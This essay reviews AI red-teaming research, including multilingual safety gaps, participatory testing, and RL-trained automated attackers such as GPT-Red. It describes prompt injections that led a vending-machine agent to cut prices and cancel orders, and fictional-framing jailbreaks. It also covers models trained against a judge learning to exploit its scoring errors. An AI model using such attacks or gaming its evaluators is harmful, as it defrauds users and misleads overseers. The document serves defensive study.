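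That holds for the five open models. Adding the proprietary model as a sixth target raised the factor for changing the target from 1.31 to about 5.7. A company choosing between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one should still expect the choice of model to matter far more.

The researchers also compare their result to the framing effect in psychology, in which people respond differently to the same problem when it is worded differently. The comparison fits length and examples better than it fits the domain of harm, because asking for psychological harm instead of physical harm changes the problem as well as the wording. If the shop's testers get more rude replies than wrongful refunds, the assistant may be more prone to rudeness than to granting refunds it shouldn't. The 1.24 therefore partly measures where the targets are weak.

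Success rates also do not measure how many new kinds of failure the attacks found. Some attacks strayed from their assignments. One set of instructions gave the example of getting a model to reproduce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*, but the simulated tester asked for a short poem about a hacker stealing the source code of a film with that title. A person would probably have asked for the passage, or asked the organisers what they meant. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

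Their broader claim is that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. This needs no experiment, since testers may miss a harm they weren't asked to find. The experiment also shows that the wording of the instructions can change the result even for a harm they list, which is a good reason to publish the instructions with the results.

### Instructions for people

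An earlier Google project, described in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), gave human testers tightly specified instructions. The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. A program filled in the blanks in each assignment, such as which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and which demographic group to target. The researchers then combined these conversations with samples from two exercises with looser instructions, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and sorted them all by subject into twenty clusters.

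The STAR paper concludes that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage. It reports that the three largest clusters account for 56 percent of the STAR conversations, 52 percent of Anthropic's and 43 percent of those from DEF CON. STAR's tight instructions therefore did not spread testers over more subjects, but they did direct them to the subjects the designers wanted, mostly race, gender and medicine. Anthropic's testers had concentrated on crime and sexual content, and many at DEF CON tried to obtain passwords and personal data. The exercises also differed in their models, testers and rewards, so the instructions may not explain all of these differences.

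The specific assignments combined race and gender, which revealed a pattern that a simpler plan would have missed. The model produced hateful or stereotyped replies more often about some groups of women who were not white, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference.

Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 44 percent of these fell into two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the 11,626 red-team conversations. Some users may have flagged answers that were useless rather than harmful, and the STAR testers could not upload files, which ruled out some ordinary uses. Still, testers rarely covered the topics that drew many of the users' complaints, whether their instructions were loose or tight.

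### Harms that are not on the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, blames such gaps partly on who writes the tests. The paper responds to people who take the success of automated attackers, such as the results from Mulla and colleagues, as a sign that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad accepts that automation searches a fixed list of harms faster and more cheaply. But the people who write the list choose harms, attacks and settings they know, and most of them currently work in English and think in terms of American or British law and institutions. A more thorough search of their list will not reveal a missing harm, which usually has to be noticed by someone familiar with a place where it occurs.

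Gaikwad offers precedents from two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by the strength of its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures, rather than from attacks on the mathematics. Researchers later found ways to recover a secret key by timing a calculation or measuring the current it used. Gaikwad points out that decades of progress in automated codebreaking had produced no attacks of this kind.

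The medical precedent is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad also cites American drug trials, most of which kept women who could become pregnant out of their early phases between 1977 and 1993.

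These cases show that a test can be sound for the people or attacks it includes and give no information about the rest, but they are weaker evidence that the remedy must come from outsiders. The papers on timing attacks and on a related method that provokes hardware errors appeared at cryptography's own conferences. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005, fifteen years before the better-known study, but nobody fixed it, so new testers would not necessarily have helped. Gaikwad also chose precedents that fit the argument, so they cannot show how often insiders find such problems without help.

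### Seventy-five prompts in six languages

Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to see whether the gap exists in a language model. The prompts came from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Kaur also examined. One program translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another labelled the replies safe or unsafe. In English, none of the 75 prompts drew an unsafe reply. Across the other five languages, 35 of 375 did (9.3 percent), ranging from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali.

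Gaikwad calculates that, if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only 0.13 percent of the time. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 prompts in five languages. A fairer test compares English with one other language at a time, prompt by prompt. Five prompts drew an unsafe reply in Tagalog but not in English, and none did the opposite. If the two languages were equally risky, the probability that all five unsafe replies would be in Tagalog would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. For Swahili and Bengali, each with eight such prompts, the probability is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4 percent. Accounting for the repeated prompts weakens the evidence of a difference but does not eliminate it.

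These figures exclude another 25 prompts, all about copyright. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so Gaikwad judged that these prompts measured ability rather than safety. The reason is sensible, but it became apparent only after the test, and the exclusion removed a part of the test in which the model had complied in English.

The machine labels are a more serious problem. If the labelling program wrongly flagged about one harmless reply in eleven in the other languages and none in English, that alone would account for the gap. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies, for instance. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested a larger version of the same program on conversations between users and AI assistants. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms, was 50.2 out of 100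 in English and 37.6 when the conversations and safety rules were in African languages. Such errors could make Gaikwad's rates too high or too low. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), on a joint exercise by government AI institutes, recommends checking AI judges by varying the model, the wording of its instructions and their language.

Even if every label is right, the probe does not test the central claim about missing harms, because each prompt came from an existing English list and translation changed only the language. The result suggests that known harms get through more often in some languages. It also shows how easily a machine can help once somebody thinks of trying those languages, since the whole test took about two hours on a laptop.

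### More failures or different ones?

Other automated work also finds more failures outside English. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, had one model hold five-turn conversations with six others, using machine translation in both directions. Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded in 40.9 percent of conversations in English, 44.7 percent in Spanish, 65.8 percent in Hindi and 71.1 percent in Japanese. One model failed in 27.0 percent of conversations in English but 65.4 percent in Japanese, which it did not officially support.

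Gaikwad cites their headline figure, that models showed up to 195 percent more failures in other languages. That figure compares five-turn conversations in those languages with a single turn in English, so it combines the effects of language and conversation length. With five turns in both, the gap was still large, with an average failure rate about 74 percent higher in Japanese than in English. But the conversations covered the same seven categories of harm in every language and involved no regional testers, so the study cannot show whether such testers would have found anything different.

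*UbuntuGuard* uses questions from an earlier project, in which 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists in six African countries wrote questions that might lead an AI system into harmful answers. Abdullahi and colleagues selected some of the English ones, and GPT-5 used them to write safety rules. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. The researchers then asked 15 models to spot the violations. All but one did worse when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language, and one specialised safety model's F1 score fell from 95.1 to 52.0.

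That is good evidence that a judge which works in English may fail in other languages. It doesn't show that the specialists thought of harms that other people would have missed, because the study had no comparison group writing questions on the same subjects. The study also depended on translation, so the languages that machines handle worst got the least testing. The researchers dropped Tumbuka because the translations were so poor, and kept only 98 of 388 test items in Igbo.

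STAR compared human testers more directly. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks against that group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly. But people were more likely to judge that the model had broken a rule when the conversation was aimed at their own group. They did so 45 percent of the time, compared with a figure for outsiders of 30 percent in the paper's text and 39 percent in a table. The difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

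The two groups of judges also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering, or "positive", stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more willing to accept a reply with a disclaimer. A team with no members of the group might therefore elicit a harmful reply and log it as a pass, as the shop's judge did when it ignored store credit. Replacing outsiders with members would risk missing some of the failures that outsiders notice.

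Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied testers who drew their attacks from their own experience. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, who face widespread prejudice in South Korea. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to draw prejudiced replies from popular chatbots. They judged 52 successful and 14 unclear. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutoring candidate and then disparages the candidate to a friend.

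No outsiders took part, so we can't tell how many of the findings depended on experience, though an outsider might never have thought of that scene. The participants also judged their own attempts. Half of the successes came from asking the model to play a prejudiced character, and STAR's judges often disagreed about whether prejudice in fiction breaks a rule. Afterwards, participants reported more distress and believed that others saw their group less favourably. The researchers recommended follow-up support after five participants had worrying reactions.

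The evidence on professional knowledge is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical staff found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. But Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who had invited psychologists to help design an AI therapy service and found that the psychologists misjudged its users. The clinical questionnaires confused people, and long assessments by an AI made some of them anxious. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for including members of the public because they try uses that specialists do not anticipate. That seems plausible, but the paper does not test it.

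The best evidence that local testers find different things comes from the planning of the nine-country exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, gives its own account of the exercise in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The organisers began with categories of bias based largely on an American benchmark, and asked 54 specialists in language, culture and society what was missing. The Indian participants asked to test for caste bias. The Vietnamese said that age bias in their country often runs against the young, whereas an American test would usually look for bias against the old. The Koreans added physical appearance, which the American benchmark covered but the organisers had left off their list.

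The testers then played ordinary users, and trained judges accepted 1,335 of their findings. About 9.5 percent were classed as country-specific problems, which included caste. Flattering questions, such as which province has the most attractive people, worked especially well, and this fits what STAR found about positive stereotypes. The exercise had no comparison team from elsewhere, so outsiders with enough time might also have thought of caste. Still, local people added to a list before testing began, which none of the translation studies shows.

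IMDA also reports that 69.4 percent of the accepted findings were in regional languages and 30.6 percent in English. This split does not measure how often attempts in each language succeeded, and IMDA warns that the testers' skill in each language affected it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later exercise in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks from applications instead of bias.

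Gaikwad writes that it would count against the argument if an automated attacker limited to an English list found harms specific to other places as often as people from those places do. None of these studies makes that comparison. It would require giving the automated attacker and the people the same target and comparable resources, then counting kinds of failure instead of successful attempts.

### Waiting for reports from users

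Perhaps developers do not need to foresee every harm. They can release a system, collect reports of what goes wrong, and add those harms to their tests and training. Such reports can reveal categories of harm that nobody had listed, and they come from the places where people use the system.

Gaikwad grants that this helps and offers a comparison as a sign of it. In late 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translated attacks got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent in Gaikwad's probe. Gaikwad says the drop is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two tests used different models, and the one in Gaikwad's probe dates from 2024, so it cannot have had two more years of training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well developers learn from incidents.

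Gaikwad's main objection is that public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news in English, so they record too few harms to people whom that news seldom covers. Faster repairs do not help with harms that never reach the database. Suppose the furniture shop, which serves customers in five languages, has a complaint form only in English. A customer who gets the wrong return deadline in another language may lose her money and never report it, even if she notices the mistake. The shop would then keep improving the English version and take the lack of complaints from other customers as a sign that the other versions work.

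A shop can translate its form, and a developer can pay people to collect reports in more languages. Gaikwad's argument is weaker against companies that do. Even then, someone must suffer the harm before anyone can report it. That may be tolerable for a late return, but not for dangerous medical advice.

Gaikwad would rather measure separately how efficiently testing searches a given list and how quickly it adds uncatalogued categories. The second measure would give credit for the Indian participants' request to test caste, which an attack success rate does not count. It would also need a rule for what qualifies as a new category, since a team could otherwise raise its score by splitting one harm into several categories.

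## AI systems that attack and judge other AI systems

The comparison that Gaikwad asks for would need a capable automated red teamer, and most such systems share one design. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming methods, describes it as a loop. One model writes an attack, the target replies, and another model evaluates the exchange. The first model then uses the evaluation to revise the attack and tries again.

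In the furniture shop, a person gives the attacker a goal, such as a refund that the rules forbid, and defines what counts as success. The models do the rest. The attacker writes a message, and the assistant declines but offers to look at the order again. The judge scores this as a failed attempt that came close, so the attacker builds its next message around the offer. This continues until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

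*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, also lets the software choose what to test. For each risk category, the software counts the tests so far, *n*, and the failures among them, *f*. It then draws a random number for each category from a beta distribution with parameters *f* + 1 and *n* − *f* + 1, and usually tests the category with the highest number. Suppose the shop's assistant has failed three of ten refund tests and none of ten rudeness tests, and nobody has yet tested its advice on wardrobes. The draws will average 0.33 for refunds, 0.08 for rudeness and 0.5 for wardrobes. The software will probably test wardrobes next, but it will still test rudeness occasionally.

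CART found more failures than replaying stored prompts did for every target with results from both methods, because it concentrates on whatever has already worked. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category once and found no failures. The 13th found one, and 58 of the last 87 tests went to two categories. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, but CART never selects a category that is missing from its list.

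### How training makes an attacker

An ordinary model with good instructions can run this loop. Developers who want a stronger attacker train one by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the most. One popular method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same goal with one another. If an attack earns reward *r*, its score is

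*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attacks with a positive score more likely and attacks with a negative score less likely. Suppose the attacker writes 16 messages to get a forbidden refund, four of them work, and each success gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker doesn't get better at that goal. Four successes also get the same scores whether they used four different tricks or one trick four times.

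Because successful attacks can be rare, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewarded attackers for more than success. The judge, GPT-4.1, also scored whether each attack kept to its goal. For attackers that reason before they write, it scored the reasoning too, because models with safety training often recognized the task as adversarial and held back. Even models without safety training had to learn where a target was weak to become good attackers.

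The same project trained a defender alongside the attacker, updating each in turn. It rewarded the defender both for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests, so refusing everything would not earn the highest reward.

### People against machines

Mulla and colleagues found a higher success rate for automation than for manual work, 69.5 percent against 47.6, but automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 against 8.0. Fewer than 2 percent of all attempts on the platform succeeded, so persistence mattered a great deal. People who solved a challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who automated. However, people rarely automate a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so most of the easy successes were counted as manual.

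The benefit of automation is clearer in two of the 30 challenges. About half of the people who used automation solved them, while nobody who worked by hand solved either. Only 33 people tried one and 26 tried the other, so the exact rates mean little.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is hard to compare human and automated attackers fairly. Open competitions attract beginners and people who resubmit the same text, so the average human result understates what a skilled person can do. Counting successes per attempt understates what a machine can do, because it can make thousands of attempts with little effort and find more failures in an afternoon even if a smaller share of its attempts succeed.

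### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. OpenAI calls GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run. It used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model and focused mostly on prompt injection.

GPT-Red works within a fixed threat model. It can change either one thing the defender will read during a task, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files. It sees the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it can change. It can try drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response. Ordinary software and language models together reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward.

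GPT-Red, the attacker, trains through self-play, learning alongside the defenders it attacks. Each round begins with a defender, an ordinary task, a place to put the attack and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests and revises it, and submits a final version. The defender then encounters the attack while doing its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender.

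OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. It removed the testers' attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the testers with a single try and better when it could test its drafts, but GPT-Red did better still. In ten other scenarios about stealing data, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stopped finding attacks on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to find them.

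GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

These results are good evidence that automated attackers can do more than repeat known tricks. They are weaker evidence that such attackers can find unfamiliar kinds of failure, since people set the goals. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. At the furniture shop, GPT-Red might be given a product review to alter and find wording that no human tester would have tried. But it would never find the gift-card fault, because its threat model excludes buying things. The threat model is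 meant to stop the attacker from using powers that a real attacker would lack.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some datasets and all tasks in which agents write software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89 percent in the best case. Against one class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4 percent.

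That last figure comes from testing the model with the same attacker that helped train it. OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted them all, though the scoring wrongly marked one as a success. These attacks are useful because they came from a separate source, but a harder test would have let people revise their attacks after seeing GPT-5.6 refuse.

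### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This would be expected when only success is rewarded, since repeating one reliable trick is enough to get the reward. OpenAI then trained against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no single trick would beat them all. In one experiment, it trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed there, so the attacker had evidently learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each defender.

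That experiment shows that the attacks vary from one defender to another. A developer testing one product also wants to know whether the attacker varies its approach to a single target. OpenAI's evidence for this is its own reading of examples, which it found strongly diverse.

Other teams have had less success in keeping attacks varied. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues found that GRPO tended to reduce the variety of attacks, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, reports that the best attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the starting model. Adding a reward for variety produced a better and more varied attacker in some runs, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor ones.

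Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the loss of attack diversity that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues had reported. Tava, who also works at Microsoft, used a different defender and a simpler reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for anything else. Three separate training runs each updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times. The main measure was the distance between embeddings of attacks on the same goal, compared with that distance for the untrained attacker. Before training, Tava decided to count a clear drop of more than a quarter as a reduction in diversity, provided that the attacker still worked.

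All three runs met the criterion at the end, keeping 63, 61 and 63 percent of their original diversity. The decline was uneven, and in two runs diversity first rose well above its starting level. The share of goals that the attacker achieved on its first try rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent. Hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for 14 percent of successful attacks early in training and 63 percent late, although one run ended with a fairly even mix of approaches.

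The size of the loss is uncertain. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can make a finding look stronger than it is. The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training began. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs kept 68 to 72 percent of the original spread. The margins of error extended above the 75 percent threshold but stayed below 100 percent, so some loss is well supported. The experiment used one defender throughout and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether more defenders would have helped or which part of the training caused the narrowing.

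A developer who wants to know whether a harmful goal is reachable is better served by a trained attacker, even though it uses a narrower range of attacks. By the end of Tava's runs, the trained attackers could reach all 26 test goals within eight tries, whereas the untrained attacker had reached between 15 and 23 percent of them. But if the developer then trains the target on the trained attacker's attacks, the target will mostly see one approach and may learn to resist little else.

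### Fooling the judge

The judge sets the reward in all this training, so models can also learn to exploit its mistakes. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues gave their defender no reward when it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since it could otherwise have escaped a bad score by changing language. Attackers in OpenAI's experiments often looked for harmless requests that the scoring code would wrongly count as rule-breaking.

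*AMT-X* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attacker, discusses a related weakness in its own design. The panel of models that decides whether an attack succeeded also guides the attacker during the attack, so the attacker may learn what the panel counts as a success instead of where the target is weak. The paper treats its attack success rate as what someone could achieve if they saw the grading rules, and it leaves to later work the use of a separate judge for the final count.

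Errors like these mostly make a target look worse than it is, but a judge can also produce a false clean result. In the NVIDIA project, both trained and untrained attackers had a success rate of zero on some goals. The software that expanded goals into detailed instructions had changed these so much that the attacks pursued one thing while the detector checked for another. A developer who saw only the zero could easily have concluded that the target was safe.

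### Retesting with the attacker that guided the repair

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in a small open target model, Qwen3-1.7B, and in its reward model, a separate model whose scores train the target to prefer some replies over others. If the target gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, further training will make the problem worse. The attacker built each request by combining a topic, an invented identity, a task and a style of persuasion from prepared lists. When a combination worked, the attacker became more likely to use its parts again.

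The attacker generated 4,000 samples in nine hours, with a discovery rate of 63.5 percent. Liang and colleagues first used the failures to retrain the reward model, so that it would stop giving high scores to harmful replies, and then used that model to retrain the target. A second round of attacks had a discovery rate of 4.3 percent.

This is stronger evidence of a general repair than SecureBio's retest of OpenAI's model, because here the attacker searched again, whereas SecureBio reused the original requests. The target had clearly become much harder for this attacker to break. Liang and colleagues also claim that the repair eliminated the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities, but their result supports this only for failures that this attacker can produce and this judge can recognise. They acknowledge that their method covers single text requests, depends on its lists, and may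 miss long or multimodal cases. The discovery rate could have fallen just as much even if failures of those kinds had not changed.

Some evidence suggests that the repair also helped with requests the attacker had not written. On HarmBench, whose requests came from other researchers, the share of replies that the judge considered completely safe rose from 75 to 95 percent, and on another collection it rose from 79 to 97 percent. However, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused also rose, from 7 to 10 percent.

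Liang and colleagues repeated the whole process with an attacker based on Ministral, a model from a different company, and got nearly the same scores, so the method does not depend on one particular attacker. A harder test would be to run the Ministral attacker against the model repaired using the Qwen attacker's findings, which would reveal any weakness that only Ministral could find.

The 4.3 percent also depends on how often the judge overlooks a harmful reply. Three security researchers checked 100 exchanges from before the repair and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96 percent of the "unsafe" ones. This is reassuring, but the sample was small. If 40 of the verdicts were "safe", for example, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a judge that is wrong about as many as 7 percent of the replies it calls safe. At that error rate, the true failure rate after the repair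 would be about 11 percent instead of 4.3. Nothing suggests that the judge was this bad, but a given error rate hides more failures when the judge passes more replies.

### Do related models miss the same things?

In the first ARES experiment, the target, the reward model, the attacker and the judge all came from the Qwen family. It is common to use the same model or related models in several roles. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both target and judge when they trained their attackers, and the NVIDIA researchers found that using the target as its own judge generally trained better attackers than using a separate, fixed judge.

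Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives customers the wrong return deadline because it misreads a clause in the shop's terms. A judge from the same model family may misread the clause the same way and approve the answer. The judge could be right about 95 percent of replies and still miss this failure every time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that models share errors. It covers more than 350 models that answered multiple-choice questions or rated résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More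 accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models in a way that accounts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and make unrelated errors will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 90 percent instead, their agreement beyond chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option.

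Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-form answers to hard questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen judge accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, although the Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent. Kim, Garg and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

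Both studies are indirect evidence about red teaming. Neither involved attacks on the models, and two models that choose the same wrong answer on a history test may still disagree about whether a reply is dangerous. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since many have one especially tempting wrong answer, and an error in the answer key would make two models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. But the findings do undermine the assumption that a judge model from another company provides an independent check.

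In some roles, closeness to the target helps. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a target was better than an outside model at explaining why an attack on it had failed, because it still had the context of the attempt. It was poor at suggesting the next attack, since it sometimes refused and sometimes made weak suggestions, perhaps deliberately. The best arrangement used the target to explain failed attacks and a separate model to attack. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and reliably broke it, so an attacker can find failures in a model it is derived from. Neither result shows which failures a related attacker misses.

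Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test by keeping one target, Kimi K2.6, and having seven models from different companies take turns as attacker and judge, in 49 combinations. The share of tests that the judge counted as failures ranged from 8.1 percent, with Gemini attacking and Claude judging, to 77.0 percent, with GPT-5.5 attacking and Gemini judging. They attribute 73.9 percent of the variation to the attacker, 5.6 percent to the judge and 20.5 percent to the particular pairing.

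The attacker's share of the variation depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which averaged 57.8 percent as an attacker, compared with 25.8 percent for the next best, Grok. Repeating the calculation on the published rates without GPT-5.5 as an attacker attributes about 40 percent of the variation to the attacker and about 22 percent to the judge. The judge also mattered when no attacker was involved. On the same stored replies from Kimi, two of the judges found no failures and another found a failure rate of 5.5 percent.

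Kimi did not seem to be lenient towards itself. As a judge it reported the second-highest average failure rate of the seven, and as an attacker it ranked fourth. But with a single target, nobody can separate a model's general ability from the effect of its relationship to the target. Kimi might be a strict judge that still ranks near the top despite being somewhat lenient towards its own replies. Rotating the target as well would show whether models do worse against related models than their other results predict. *AMT-X* has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its attacker came from the same company as two of its targets, and the paper says it cannot rule out an effect.

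Zhang and colleagues also had six other models review all 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi was attacker, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with Kimi's verdict 98.9 percent of the time. They saw it only after making their own assessment, but the researchers warn that it may still have influenced them. They also warn that all the models may share the same assumptions. If all seven considered a flattering stereotype harmless, for example, they would have agreed unanimously.

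## Whether a second team finds what the first one missed

Agreement between testers is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Some engineers have built safety-critical software on the same assumption, using a method called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system was disconnected if their outputs differed. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with the idea again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

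Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities in Virginia and California each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared every answer with that of another program they had good reason to trust.

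Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program 936 times, and they failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

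About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Red teams look for faults instead of writing programs, but they too may all have trouble with the same things.

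### Why separate teams miss the same things

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical explanation, which Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, later applied to the search for faults. For each failure, let *t* be the chance that a randomly chosen team misses it. Two such teams, working separately, both miss it with probability *t*². Averaged over all failures, the chance that both miss is E[*t*²], where E stands for the average. The variance of *t* is E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])², and a variance cannot be negative, so

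E[*t*²] ≥ (E[*t*])².

Unless every failure is equally hard to find, two teams will miss more of the same failures than you would expect from their average success rate, even if they never communicate.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has 100 different failures. Fifty are easy to find, and any team of the usual kind finds each with probability 0.9. The other 50 are hard to find, perhaps because they involve photographs or product reviews, and such a team finds each with probability 0.1. On average, a team finds 45 easy failures and 5 hard ones, or 50 in all.

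The shop hires a second team of the same kind. Of the 50 failures the first team missed, 45 are hard, so the second team should find only 9 and leave 41. The formula gives the same answer, since E[*t*²] is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 0.41. If every failure had a 50 percent chance of being found, the second team would find half of the 50 and leave 25.

Adding teams reduces the number of undiscovered failures slowly. After *n* teams, the expected number left is 50 × (0.1ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ). It takes 22 teams to bring this below five, whereas five teams would be enough if all the failures were equally hard to find. Failures that every team is certain to miss, such as the gift-card fault when no team has a gift card, would remain no matter how many teams looked.

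By the same arithmetic, a second clean result is weaker evidence than the first. Before anyone has tested the assistant, a team has a 50 percent chance of missing a randomly chosen failure. Once one team has missed it, the failure is probably hard to find, and a second team of the same kind has an 82 percent chance of missing it too.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Researchers can use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many failures neither found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

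In the shop example, the two teams find 50 failures each and share 41, so together they have found 59. The second team found 41 of the first team's 50, or 82 percent. If it also found 82 percent of all the failures, there must be 50/0.82, or about 61. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

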